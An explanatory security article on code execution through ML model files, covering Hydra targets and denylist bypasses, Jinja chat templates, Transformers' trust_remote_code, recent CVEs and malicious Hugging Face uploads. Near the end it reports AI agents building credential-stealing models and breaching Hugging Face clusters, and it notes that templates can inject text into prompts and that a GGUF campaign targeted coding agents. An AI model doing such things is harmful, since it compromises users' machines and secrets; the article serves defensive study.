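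Many people may have been exposed. Unit 42 counted over 700 models in NeMo's format on Hugging Face, some among the site's most popular, and hundreds of thousands of downloads of Salesforce's models. FlexTok models had tens of thousands of downloads, and apparently only EPFL had published any. In October 2025, Unit 42 also identified over a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, almost 50 of which use Hydra "in some manner". However, a library may use Hydra only for its developers' own training scripts, and Unit 42 demonstrated the flaw in only three libraries.

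As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no malicious model that used these flaws. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells Prisma AIRS, the product that found the flaws. According to the company's *Understanding Model Threats*, its scanner flags models with suspicious Hydra targets in their metadata. But the central finding doesn't depend on the company's word, since the developers of all three libraries changed their code in response.

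A careful user would have had trouble spotting such a model. Hugging Face shows which functions a pickle refers to. At the time of the study, it had no comparable display for the metadata of these files and did not mark NeMo or safetensors files as potentially unsafe. An attacker could have republished a popular model with a real or claimed improvement, as many hobbyists do, and changed only the settings.

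### One function, many names

After Unit 42's discovery, Hydra's maintainers added a warning to the documentation and a denylist of dangerous functions. Hydra compared the text of each `_target_` with the names on the list before importing anything. Unit 42 found this easy to get around, because a Python function can have many names.

Suppose that an application has a file `my_app/shapes.py` that begins with `import math`. After this line, `math` is an item inside the module `my_app.shapes`, just like anything the file defines itself. So `math.sqrt` and `my_app.shapes.math.sqrt` lead to the same square-root function. Suppose also, for the sake of a harmless example, that the developers want to stop configuration files from calling it:

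| Check | `math.sqrt` | `my_app.shapes.math.sqrt` |
|---|---|---|
| A denylist that contains `math.sqrt` | Refuses | Permits |
| An allowlist of names that begin with `my_app.` | Refuses | Permits |
| The same allowlist, plus a check of the module that defines the function | Refuses | Refuses |

Adding the second name to the denylist would not complete it. Almost every Python module imports others, so each installed package creates more names for the same functions, and Hydra's developers can't know which packages a user has installed. An allowlist, as in the second row, is usually a stronger defence, but it has the same weakness if it checks only how a name begins.

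NeMo's developers addressed this by checking the object as well as the name. Their function `safe_instantiate` finds every `_target_` value in the configuration, including nested ones, and validates each before Hydra calls anything. It first compares the name with a list of permitted prefixes, for packages such as NeMo and PyTorch. It then imports the target and checks whether it is a subclass of an expected class and whether its module is on a list of expected modules. Python records a function's module with the function itself, so the module check gives the same result whichever name was used to reach the function. In an example from Unit 42, a target's name starts with NeMo's own package but refers to an operating-system function. The name would pass the prefix check, but the second check rejects the function.

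By checking the prefix first, NeMo avoids running an arbitrary module's code merely to find out whether it should import that module.

Correctly identifying every target is not enough, because some functions call other functions. Python's built-in `map` takes a function as an argument and applies it to every item of a list. If a configuration may call `map`, the risk depends on which function it passes as the argument. Hydra's *Restricted targets*, the maintainers' list of what version 1.4 blocks or treats with special care, covers many such cases, including functions that look up an attribute by name and text-formatting methods that can reach into an object's internals. The maintainers rejected one harmless use of Python's `vars` along with the risky one because a simple, overly strict rule was easier to get right.

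### What "fixed in 1.3.4" means

Hydra first released its denylist in version 1.3.4, after Unit 42 had published its study. The flaw in earlier versions received its own CVE number in August 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-68508 Detail* (2026) lists "model metadata" among the kinds of untrusted input that could lead to code execution, and gives the issue as fixed in 1.3.4. Programs that need a blocked function can override the denylist with `HYDRA_INSTANTIATE_ALLOWLIST_OVERRIDE`.

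The threat model in Hydra's security guide, *Execution whitelist*, still requires configurations for version 1.3 to come from a trusted source. The maintainers do not claim that version 1.3.4 makes strangers' configurations safe to load, though a team could easily conclude this if its vulnerability scanner reports that version as patched.

The CVE arguably belongs to the applications that use Hydra, not to Hydra itself. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Hydra-Core package* (2026) notes that Hydra isn't a network service, and that an attack needs some other program to load the attacker's configuration and pass it to `instantiate`. PyYAML's maintainers made much the same argument about `yaml.load` in 2017. The argument correctly identifies who made the mistake, but three separate groups of professional developers made it with Hydra, which suggests that a warning in the manual isn't enough.

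In version 1.4, an application sets its allowlist in Python code:

```python
with execution_whitelist("my_app.*"):
    opt = instantiate(cfg.optimizer)
```

With this allowlist in place, Hydra builds `my_app.Optimizer` and refuses `builtins.print`. A wildcard can cover an application's own package or a third-party one, but Hydra rejects a bare `*`, and the programmer must list each function from Python's standard library separately. The list has to be in the code, because a configuration that could supply its own allowlist could permit anything. Under Hydra's *Scopes and application integration*, a library such as a training framework permits its own models and datasets, and the application that uses it adds its own classes, so neither developer has to know the other's list. The permission may not carry over to threads that the application starts, so the programmer has to set it again there.

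The allowlist controls only which functions Hydra can call. If a team permits a function that opens files or starts programs, whoever writes the configuration can choose the file or program. The maintainers suggest writing narrow functions for configurations to call instead of permitting general ones.

Hydra is phasing in the change over two versions. According to its *Current breaking changes*, version 1.4 only warns about an application without an allowlist and still applies the old denylist to it. Version 1.5 will turn the warning into an error unless the programmer disables the checks with a setting whose name begins with `UNSAFE`. An earlier draft of the migration guide, Hydra's *Instantiate target whitelist*, explains that the change is needed because people sometimes bundle configurations with "packages, models, checkpoints, or other downloaded artifacts".

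Many people still install versions with no denylist. pepy.tech's download statistics page, *hydra-core*, shows that version 1.3.2 accounted for 27.7% of downloads in the quarter to November 2026, more than any other version. Versions 1.3.0, 1.3.2 and 1.3.3, which all predate the fix, together made up about 30%. These figures include automated test systems, which may download the same package many times a day, so they aren't a direct count of exposed machines. Updating Hydra also doesn't help libraries that have their own version of `instantiate`, such as NVIDIA's Megatron Bridge.

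### Chat templates

Many language models also come with a chat template, a piece of configuration written as a program. The template converts a conversation, stored as a list of messages, into the single string the model expects, with markers to show where each turn begins. Model publishers write these templates in Jinja, a language web developers use to generate pages, and store them with the tokenizer's settings or in a separate file. GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, includes the template in the metadata of the file that holds the weights.

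Jinja has loops and conditions, and a template can read the attributes of Python objects and call their methods. This is dangerous because attributes lead from one object to another, so a template can start from an ordinary string or list and eventually reach Python's internals and the functions that run commands. Jinja therefore provides a sandbox, a restricted mode that intercepts attribute lookups and calls while the template runs. It blocks access to attributes whose names begin with an underscore, which is how Python marks most of its internals, and blocks calls to functions that a programmer has marked as unsafe. A stricter version, which the Transformers library uses, also prevents the template from changing the application's lists and dictionaries.

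The protection depends on the program that reads the template, as it does with YAML. The llama-cpp-python library, which runs GGUF models from Python, rendered templates without a sandbox until version 0.2.72 in 2024, so a model's metadata could run arbitrary code (CVE-2024-34359). Jinja's developers have also fixed two flaws in the sandbox itself, one in version 3.1.5 and one in 3.1.6, that let a template reach Python's string-formatting method indirectly, bypassing the sandbox's check. Hydra's maintainers block the same method as a target.

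A program usually runs the template when it prepares a conversation, not when it loads the weights, so a test that only loads the model may never run the template. The sandbox doesn't restrict the text that a template produces, so a template that never accesses the operating system can still add a sentence to every prompt, and the model will read it as part of its instructions.

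## What does trust_remote_code download and run?

A Hugging Face model repository, unlike a pickle or a Hydra file, can supply new Python code. The Transformers library downloads and runs that code if the user passes `trust_remote_code=True`.

### Why a model comes with code

The Transformers library already contains the code to run most models, but not yet the code for new designs. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) explains that early neural networks consisted of standard layers, which a configuration file could describe completely. Many newer language models have their own form of attention (the step that relates each part of the input to the others) or way of encoding word order. A configuration setting can select a calculation that the library already contains, but it can't describe a new one. If publishers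 uploaded only the weights, every user would have to write the missing code themselves.

Hugging Face also uses remote code to make the Transformers library smaller. According to the release notes in *pypi transformers 4.56.0*, the developers moved DoLa and contrastive search, two methods of choosing a model's next word, out of the library and into separate repositories. Anyone who wants to use either method now has to run remote code.

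### From `config.json` to a running class

Hugging Face's *Customizing models* uses an image classifier called ResNet as its example. The repository holds the weights, a `config.json` and two Python files, `configuration_resnet.py` and `modeling_resnet.py`. A user loads it like this:

```python
model = AutoModelForImageClassification.from_pretrained(
    "sgugger/custom-resnet50d", trust_remote_code=True
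)
```

`AutoModelForImageClassification` isn't a model itself. It chooses a model class according to the configuration file, so that the user doesn't need to know the class's name. For a custom model, `config.json` contains an `auto_map` entry:

```json
"auto_map": {
    "AutoConfig": "configuration_resnet.ResnetConfig",
    "AutoModelForImageClassification": "modeling_resnet.ResnetModelForImageClassification"
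}
```

In each value, the part before the dot is a Python file and the part after it is a class in that file. Loading then goes as follows:

1. Transformers downloads `config.json` and finds `auto_map`.
2. It checks whether the caller has permitted remote code.
3. It downloads `configuration_resnet.py`, with any neighbouring files that this one imports, and copies them into the module cache, a folder that is normally `~/.cache/huggingface/modules`.
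4. It imports the file, takes the class `ResnetConfig` from it, and uses that class to hold the model's settings.
5. It does the same with `modeling_resnet.py` and the model class.
6. It creates the model and copies the weights into it.

The import in step 4 runs the file from top to bottom. If `configuration_resnet.py` began with `print("hello")`, Python would print the word before the library created a model or read any weights. GitLink's *Allow remote code repo names to contain*, a copy of a change to Transformers, shows that the library then gets the class by name with `getattr`. Hydra uses the same lookup, but here the model's publisher wrote the module.

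The configuration class loads first, so calling `AutoConfig` with `trust_remote_code=True` runs the publisher's code, even if the user only wants to see how many layers a model has. Tokenizers and image processors can have their own Python files.

Python imports the module cache as a package named `transformers_modules`. In a GitHub pull request, a developer printed the full name of a class loaded from an Alibaba repository. It consisted of `transformers_modules`, the owner, the repository, a 40-character commit hash (Git's identifier for one version of the files), the file `modeling_qwen` and the class `Qwen2Model`. Transformers has its own `Qwen2Model`, so the class name alone isn't enough to tell whose code is running.

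A call in a pickle runs while the file loads, but remote code also runs whenever someone uses the model, because its `forward` method processes every input. A test that covers only loading would miss code that is set to act on the hundredth request. The cached files are also ordinary Python source that no package manager installed, which complicates integrity policies.

### What the flag permits

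`trust_remote_code` controls whether the library may import Python code from the repository. It doesn't limit what that code does once imported. Turning the flag off also doesn't make a pickled weights file safe, because the flag doesn't control unpickling.

Hugging Face gives the default for `trust_remote_code` as `False`, but omitting the argument behaves differently from passing `False`. According to the source on GitLink, if the caller omits it and the model needs remote code, the library prompts the user and waits a limited time for an answer. An explicit `False` raises an error immediately. Someone at a terminal can therefore still allow the code by typing a letter, while an unattended job fails because nobody answers.

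Siddiq and colleagues also read about 600 discussions among developers, mostly on GitHub. Some developers believed that the flag only allowed the library to read a model's metadata. Others confused it with the setting that selects a model's version, and thought that setting one also set the other. Publishers add to the confusion by including the flag where it isn't needed. In *Unused `trust_remote_code` arg*, michaelfeil asked why a model's instructions included the flag when the repository contained no custom code, and was told it could be removed. An unneeded flag has no effect when a user copies it, but it would allow the library to load any Python file added to the repository later.

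Sometimes another library determines whether remote code is trusted. NVIDIA's *bridge.models.hf_pretrained.utils* documents a Megatron Bridge function called `is_safe_repo`, which uses the caller's value if the caller has passed `True` or `False`. Otherwise, the function checks a list of publishers that includes `google`, `meta-llama` and `deepseek-ai`. This is convenient, and the publishers are well known, but the list also covers whatever those accounts upload in future, including anything uploaded by someone who has stolen a password.

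### Pinning a version

By default, Transformers downloads files from a repository's `main` branch, which the publisher can change at any time, so a user might read the code and later run a different version. To prevent this, Hugging Face suggests passing a commit hash as the `revision` argument. The argument also accepts a branch or tag name, but the repository's owner can move either to a different commit, so only a commit hash keeps the code fixed.

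How much this helps depends on the attack. Siddiq and colleagues describe three:

- An attacker copies a good model, adds harmful code and publishes the result as an improved version. Pinning is no use, because the commit that the user pins is already malicious.
- An attacker takes over a trusted account and changes a popular model. A user who pinned an earlier commit keeps the old code.
- An attacker changes the files on their way to the user or in the user's cache. In the module cache the commit hash is just part of a folder name, and anyone who can write there can edit the file underneath without changing it.

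The code may also be in a different repository from the weights, in which case the `auto_map` value starts with that repository's name and two hyphens. Pinning the weights then leaves the code unpinned unless the user also sets a second argument, `code_revision`. The class loader in vLLM's *dynamic module*, part of a popular program for serving language models, takes separate revisions for the weights and the code. Transformers has not always passed `code_revision` on. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a change in version 5.22.0, from 29 October, that forwards it to "every pipeline loader". Before that release, a user who had pinned the code but loaded the model through a pipeline, the library's simplest interface, could still have received the latest version of some component.

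Pinned code can still download unpinned content. Siddiq and colleagues ran the code checker Bandit on Hugging Face repositories, and its most common medium-severity warning was for unsafe downloads from Hugging Face (3,803 cases).

Pinning also creates maintenance work, because the old code doesn't always work with new versions of Transformers. On the same day as version 5.22.0, the library's developers released 5.21.1 because a recent change had broken remote code loading in vLLM. A team with pinned code may have to choose between staying on an old version of the library and reviewing a new version of the code.

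### PyTorch Hub's `trust_repo`

PyTorch has a similar feature, `torch.hub`, which imports a file named `hubconf.py` from a repository to build the model. The corresponding setting, `trust_repo`, can make PyTorch prompt for confirmation before it runs a repository's code. PyTorch's documentation warns users that "models are programs".

All 26 repositories that Siddiq and colleagues found on PyTorch Hub depend on custom code, so a user who refuses to trust one of them can't load its model. On Hugging Face, most models load without custom code, so a request for trust is unusual enough to be worth checking, and the user can often pick another model.

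The platforms also differ in how they check uploads. Hugging Face scans every upload for malware, dangerous pickles and leaked passwords. Maintainers of OpenMMLab, a collection of computer-vision models, review each contribution. Siddiq and colleagues found no documented scanning of uploads at PyTorch Hub, ModelScope or OpenCSG, and none of the five platforms runs custom code in a sandbox while a model loads.

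### What the analysers found

Siddiq and colleagues counted the repositories with custom code on all five platforms:

| Platform | Repositories with custom code | All repositories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 2,107,935 | 1.74% |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 192,556 | 3.20% |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | 68,736 | 4.65% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% |

They included a repository if it had the tag `custom_code` or a file with a telltale name, such as `hubconf.py`, `__init__.py` or anything beginning with `modeling_`. They included every repository from OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library. The count for Hugging Face is probably somewhat too high, because an `__init__.py` file can be there for reasons unrelated to loading. Nearly two-thirds of the Hugging Face repositories were for text generation.

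The repositories contained 128,487 Python files, many of them training scripts and leftover files that never run when a user loads the model. To exclude these, the researchers started from the files that a loader imports and traced which functions call which others. This left 67,009 files, or 52%. The tracing may have missed some files because Python imports can be determined at runtime.

They then ran four tools on those files. These are the results for Hugging Face:

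| Tool | What it looks for | Repositories flagged | Most common match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Risky habits in Python code | 2,824 (7.70%) | `assert` statements, 78% of matches |
| Semgrep | Risky patterns in code | 1,691 (4.60%) | NumPy inside PyTorch code, 42% |
| CodeQL | Unsafe flows of data | 1,894 (5.16%) | Comparisons that could leak a secret through their timing, 98% |
| YARA | Signatures of known malware and file types | 2,562 (6.98%) | The signature of a 3D graphics format, 83% |

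These are mostly security smells, patterns that sometimes accompany a flaw. An `assert` statement, which stops a program if a condition is false, is rarely dangerous. Bandit also reported 10,097 hard-coded passwords on Hugging Face, but many of these are probably not passwords. Its rule looks for variable names that contain words such as "token", which in a language model means a piece of text, so a harmless setting called `pad_token` can trigger it.

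Semgrep's more serious matches include 1,557 uses of pickle in PyTorch code and 494 uses of `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. The study did not test whether an outsider could get their own data to those lines, which would be needed to prove a flaw. These patterns matter when an honest publisher's code handles a file or request from somebody else, since a malicious publisher can already write any code they like.

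The study found no confirmed malware either. YARA mainly matched file formats and the names of virtual machines, which Siddiq and colleagues treat as clues about a file's contents, not evidence of an attack. They also tried ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit, which found nothing in the code that runs on loading. But these tools mainly inspect saved model files, not Python source, so this is only weak evidence that the code is clean.

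### Three flaws in 2026

All this assumes that remote code stays out when the flag is off. In 2026 researchers published three flaws in Transformers for which this was not true, or not entirely true:

| CVE | What happened although the caller had not agreed | Last affected version | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | A field in `config.json` led the library to download and run code | 5.2.x | 5.3.0 |
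| CVE-2026-5241 | A value in `config.json` replaced the caller's `False`, and code ran | 5.4.x | 5.5.0 |
| CVE-2026-80047 | The library saved code to disk before asking, but did not run it | 5.16.1 | 5.17.0 |

**CVE-2026-4372** allowed a model's `config.json` to make Transformers import a Python package chosen by the publisher without checking `trust_remote_code`. To speed models up, Transformers has been able since version 4.50.0 to download kernels, small packages of fast low-level code, from Hugging Face, including kernels that compute attention. The internal field `_attn_implementation_internal` records which attention implementation a model uses, and the library's own code was supposed to set it. But Transformers copied every field in `config.json` onto the configuration object, including internal ones, so a publisher could point this field to their own repository and the library would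 import the package there.

OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry in an open-source vulnerability database, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*, by Pluto Security, the company that found the flaw, gives a narrower range of 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only if the optional `kernels` package is installed. Pluto traced the vulnerable path to an August 2025 code change, so its range is more believable. A vulnerability scanner that relies on the CVE record will flag older installations that never had the flaw.

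Pluto counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions during the six months before the fix, but only about 1.7 million downloads of `kernels`. The `kernels` figure is a much better guide to how many installations were at risk, although Pluto points out that those installations include many of the GPU servers that attackers would most like to reach.

Pluto reported the flaw on 23 February 2026, and Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March. The release notes mentioned "a security vulnerability" in a list of kernel changes, with no CVE number or severity. The CVE appeared 81 days later. Almost three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

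With the fix, `config.json` can no longer set that field or a similar one, and kernels from outside Hugging Face's official `kernels-community` account now need `trust_remote_code=True`. Pluto criticizes the first change for being a denylist, which has only two names on it.

**CVE-2026-5241** affected only LightGlue, a model family that matches points between two pictures. A LightGlue configuration contains the configuration of a second model, which Transformers loads with a separate call. According to MITRE's *Policy Bypass in LightGlue Nested Config Resolution in huggingface/transformers* (2026), the library took the value of `trust_remote_code` for this inner call from `config.json`. If the user passed `False` and the publisher had set `True` in that file, the library used `False` for the outer model and `True` for the inner one.

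The databases disagree about which versions this flaw affects. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2290* (2026) gives 5.2.0, the version named in the original description, as the last affected version. MITRE's record and GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) list every version before 5.5.0 as affected. According to *Release v5.5.0*, the developers removed support for remote code from LightGlue in 5.5.0, so users of 5.3 and 5.4 should assume that they are affected.

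Removing the feature caused problems for honest publishers. One variant of LightGlue finds points with a different method, called DISK, which needs remote code. According to its model card, Hugging Face's *lightglue disk*, the variant works with Transformers "up to v5.4.0". Anyone who follows that advice stays on a version with the flaw.

**CVE-2026-80047** is milder. Publishers can supply text-generation methods that the library lacks by including a file named `custom_generate/generate.py` in a repository. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, explains in *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* that Transformers copied this file into the module cache before asking the user for permission. If the user said no, the library didn't run the file but left it in the cache.

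A later load that the user does trust might pick up the leftover file. OSV's *CVE-2026-80047* (2026) rates the flaw 7.8 out of 10, the same as CVE-2026-4372. That score seems high for a flaw that runs no code by itself. Paths in the module cache normally include the owner, repository and commit, so one publisher's file should not easily end up in another publisher's model.

When CERT/CC first published the note on 1 September, it listed 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 as the affected versions and said no fix was available. By 24 September it had changed the range to 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 and named 5.17.0 as the fixed version. A team that read only the original note might have thought 5.9 was safe. The original note also advised people to inspect or clear the module cache. This is still sensible after an update, because a file saved by an older release may still be there.

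### A decision that belongs to the caller

The first two flaws have the same cause. The library read permission to run outside code from `config.json`, which the publisher writes, when that decision belongs to the person or program loading the model. The file can reasonably set the number of layers, but it can't grant this permission, for the same reason that Hydra's allowlist has to be in the application's code. The mistake was plain with LightGlue, whose file contained a setting called `trust_remote_code`, but harder to see with the kernels, where a field that looked like a performance option had become a way to choose code.

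CVE-2026-80047 differs a little in that the mere presence of a file made the library act before the caller had answered. No setting in the repository overrode the caller's choice.

SemanticDiff's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`* records a related mistake that the developers corrected in June 2026. Transformers required the user's permission to run a custom generation method from Hugging Face, but ran the same file without permission if it was in a folder on the user's machine. Many people download a repository first and load it from disk later, and the code in that folder is still the publisher's.

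## How common are these files, and have they been used in attacks?

Fewer than 2% of Hugging Face repositories contain custom code, but pickle files are much more common. Kellas and colleagues found them in 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two groups counted different things, so the difference between their figures doesn't show that pickle use fell that much.

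### All popular models and new popular models

To learn what people were downloading, Kellas and colleagues examined every Hugging Face repository with at least 1,000 downloads a month, at ten points from January 2023 to March 2025. The number of these repositories grew from 2,296 to 16,661 over that period. Qin and colleagues used almost the same threshold but left out repositories more than a year old.

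| | Kellas and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Popular repositories included | All, whatever their age | Only those created from July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Number of repositories | 16,661 | 10,023 |
| Share with pickle files | 44.9% | 9.3% |
| How they identified pickle | File extension | File extension, then a scan result or a test of the file |

The 44.9% is a share of popular repositories of any age, while the 9.3% is a share of new ones, so a model from 2021 that people still download counts only towards the first figure. If all 16,661 repositories had stayed popular and kept their files, and the 10,023 new ones had joined them, pickle's share of the total would be about 32%. This figure is only an illustration, because it ignores repositories that lost their users and those created between the two surveys. But it shows how slowly the overall share falls even when most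 new publishers avoid pickle.

The groups also identified pickle files differently. Kellas and colleagues relied on seven extensions, including `.bin`, `.pt` and `.pkl`, but caution that an extension is only a hint about a file's contents. They put `.ckpt`, `.npy` and `.nemo` files in a separate category, although these can also contain pickles. Qin and colleagues started with 10,125 files that had one of 13 extensions. Hugging Face's pickle scanner had results for 8,859 of them, which the researchers took as proof that those files used pickle. They checked the remaining 1,266 themselves and found that 685 used pickle, 580 did not, and one was inaccessible. Relying on extensions alone would have added only those 580 files, about 6% of the total, so the difference in method probably explains little of the gap.

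The 44.9% is a better guide to what a user or cluster is likely to come across, since people load old models as well as new ones, while the 9.3% better reflects what publishers now choose. That smaller share still amounts to 929 repositories with 9,544 pickle files. The most popular file, from OpenAI, has 7.2 million downloads a month, and NVIDIA and IBM published some of the others.

### What 2.1 billion downloads means

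Kellas and colleagues report that repositories with pickle files were downloaded over 2.1 billion times a month. About 1.7 billion of those downloads were of repositories that also had the model in safetensors format. These figures don't show how many people opened the pickle copy, because they count downloads of repositories and one cluster can download the same model many times.

The remaining 400 million or so are more worrying, because those repositories offered the model only as a pickle. These repositories included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models and over 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. Their total number is less clear, because the paper gives the share of pickle-only models as 21%, but its count of 4,553 pickle-only repositories would be 27% of the 16,661.

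Many repositories with both formats keep the pickle for older software. Meta released Llama 3.1, for instance, in safetensors with a pickle copy as a backup. Deleting such a copy could break any program that loads the file by name, while keeping it is little burden for the publisher.

Kellas and colleagues found new pickles in fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1. These pickles held the training arguments, the settings used for fine-tuning. The original developers had released all three models in safetensors, so a repository can gain a pickle when someone adapts a model, even if the model's weights were never stored in one. The researchers also note that PyTorch users are familiar with pickle and that converting a model to another format can go wrong. They expect pickle models to remain a risk for the next few years.

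### Flags and confirmed attacks

Most pickle files are harmless, and the harmful ones are harder to count than pickle files overall. Protect AI, a security company whose scanner Hugging Face uses, reported in April 2025 that it had found 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, or about seven per model. An issue is a match with one of the scanner's rules, so the total measures how often files contained something an attacker might use, not the number of attackers.

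Hugging Face's scanner can flag harmless models. Kellas and colleagues describe one called `ner-english-fast`, which finds names in English text and had over a million downloads. The scanner marked some of its imports as suspicious. The researchers went through the file's operations, then read the source code of flair, the library that produced it, and concluded that the model was benign. Few users would do that much work before loading a model.

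Qin and colleagues did similar work on a larger scale. Of the 8,859 files with a scan result, Hugging Face had labelled 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers read the instructions in all 21 unsafe files and found nothing malicious. Most were fine-tuned versions of YOLO, a family of models that find objects in pictures, and used Python's `getattr` function to rebuild part of the model. The researchers also read the 685 pickle files that Hugging Face had not successfully scanned and found no attacks. They didn't read the thousands labelled "safe" or "caution". The survey covered popular repositories, so it is weak evidence about attackers' uploads, which may never reach 1,000 downloads a month.

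A count of "malicious" models on a hub may include a good deal of work by security researchers. Kellas and colleagues tested their defence on 84 malicious models, some real and some synthetic. Qin and colleagues reused this collection but removed one model that proved harmless when they inspected it and ran it in a sandbox, and they added nine of their own that each print "Yippie!". The small language model they used to judge the resulting 92 files failed to flag 24, which they describe as obvious demonstrations of an attack that do no harm. One file in the collection has "bsidesSF" in its name, after a security conference in San Francisco.

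### Malicious models on Hugging Face

Real attacks have also occurred. Kellas and colleagues report that almost all known malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle. Their payloads steal credentials, open reverse shells, read sensitive files and make network connections. Kellas and colleagues also cite a study that found a fivefold rise in the rate of malicious uploads from one year to the next. Better scanning or more demonstrations could account for some of that rise, so it isn't a direct measure of criminal activity.

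A model published on 24 November 2026 combined all the main techniques. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises an investigation by the security company JFrog into the model, `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, which contained a credential-stealing program instead of real weights. Its `auto_map` entry pointed to the attacker's Python files, two pickle files contained the same program, and the chat template included code meant to break out of Jinja's sandbox.

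The program looked for secrets that model servers hold. It collected environment variables, where administrators often put passwords and access keys, and the token that identifies the server to Kubernetes, a system for running software across a cluster. It also recorded details of the machine and its GPUs, then uploaded everything to the attacker's Hugging Face repository.

The program's first victim was the machine that had built it, where it ran fourteen seconds after the upload and published the machine's secrets. Those secrets showed that the maker was ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive hacking, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog has not identified the person directing it. Five hours after the first upload, the same account uploaded a second malicious model, which contained no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning about it.

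By the end of that day the site had shut down the attacker's 13 repositories, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. ThreatRoundup notes that PyTorch's current default would have blocked the pickles and the Transformers sandbox would have blocked the template. With both protections in place, the attack depended on users having enabled remote code.

### When the user runs the malware

Two other cases from 2026 are easy to mistake for load-time code execution. In May, a repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` topped Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word. The main change was an instruction to download the repository and run `start.bat` or `loader.py`.

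The script `loader.py` displayed fake training output while it fetched further commands from the internet. On Windows, these commands installed an infostealer, a program that collects private data and sends it to the attacker. This one took browser passwords and cookies, Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. On Linux and macOS, the attack failed silently.

The `privacy-filter` repository gained about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, but HiddenLayer considers both numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". All but ten of the accounts that liked it had names that looked automatically generated and followed one of two patterns. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with a nearly identical loader. Hugging Face removed `privacy-filter` after HiddenLayer reported it.

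The victims ran a program by hand, as the description told them to, so neither a safer weights format nor leaving `trust_remote_code` off would have protected them. The case is better evidence that people trust popular repositories than that model formats are dangerous.

In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models with a total of 2,428 downloads. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows remote-access program after the last of the weights, in a part of the file that software doesn't need to read to run the model. The attacker later changed the chat template so that the model would print a command for unpacking the program. Loading the file did not run the program, and someone still had to run the command. A second campaign targeted coding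 agents, which can run commands without a person typing them.

The "victims" in Düzgün's title are downloads. Some of the people who downloaded the file may never have opened it, used Windows or run the command, and some downloads may have come from automated scanners. Five models in over three million is a very low rate, but the search was for malware in GGUF files, so the rate can't be applied to pickles or remote code. None of these studies measures how many people or organisations load-time code execution has harmed.

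### Attacks inside a cluster

When PyTorch's developers made `weights_only=True` the default, they cited an attack at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In the announcement, *BC-Breaking Change*, mikaylagawarecki wrote that an intern had attacked training on a large cluster by putting code-execution exploits into model checkpoints, "among other things". This would be a clear example of the danger that a team's own checkpoints pose on shared storage, but there is little public evidence that the intern used checkpoints.

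ByteDance dismissed the intern in August 2024 and later sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company said the intern had tampered with a research project's code in June and July because of a dispute over computing resources. It said its official projects were unaffected. Fortune (2024) reported that social media posts had put the damage at up to $10 million. ByteDance said that this figure and a claim that 8,000 GPUs were involved were seriously exaggerated.

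The court of first instance awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, according to 杨 (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* on the Chinese news site DoNews. The company has appealed, and iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reported that the case was still open in October 2026. That month the intern gave a different account on a podcast. They admitted using a GPT-written program to stop or freeze a fellow intern's jobs about five times over ten days. They said that person had been stopping other people's jobs, and they denied "poisoning" any models.

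Former colleagues replied with a long document that makes much more serious allegations. Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) summarises their claims, which five people signed with their own names. They say the sabotage ran from March 2024 to late July. They allege that the intern altered an optimizer so that each step made the model worse, and changed how the data was shuffled so that nobody could reproduce a failure. They also allege a backdoor on shared storage that accepted remote commands. iFeng's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026) adds that scripts allegedly used administrator rights to replace PyTorch's own files, then restored the files' dates to hide the change. It stresses that all these claims come from one side.

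Neither ByteDance's account nor the intern's confirms that checkpoints contained exploits. The intern's colleagues describe a different kind of tampering: someone had added noise to the weights of a text encoder in a shared folder, and training recovered only after a researcher downloaded a fresh copy from Hugging Face. Noise in the weights doesn't run code, and a safetensors file can contain it as easily as a pickle can. If the colleagues are right, the intern could also change the training software directly, so he wouldn't have needed a pickle to run code. The case is therefore better evidence that insiders attack training clusters than it is for any claim about checkpoint formats.

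There is firmer evidence that a configuration file can give an attacker access to a cluster. According to HiddenLayer, in July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face through the code that loads dataset configurations, ran its own code in a production cluster and gained control of several internal clusters. Hugging Face said it had seen no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

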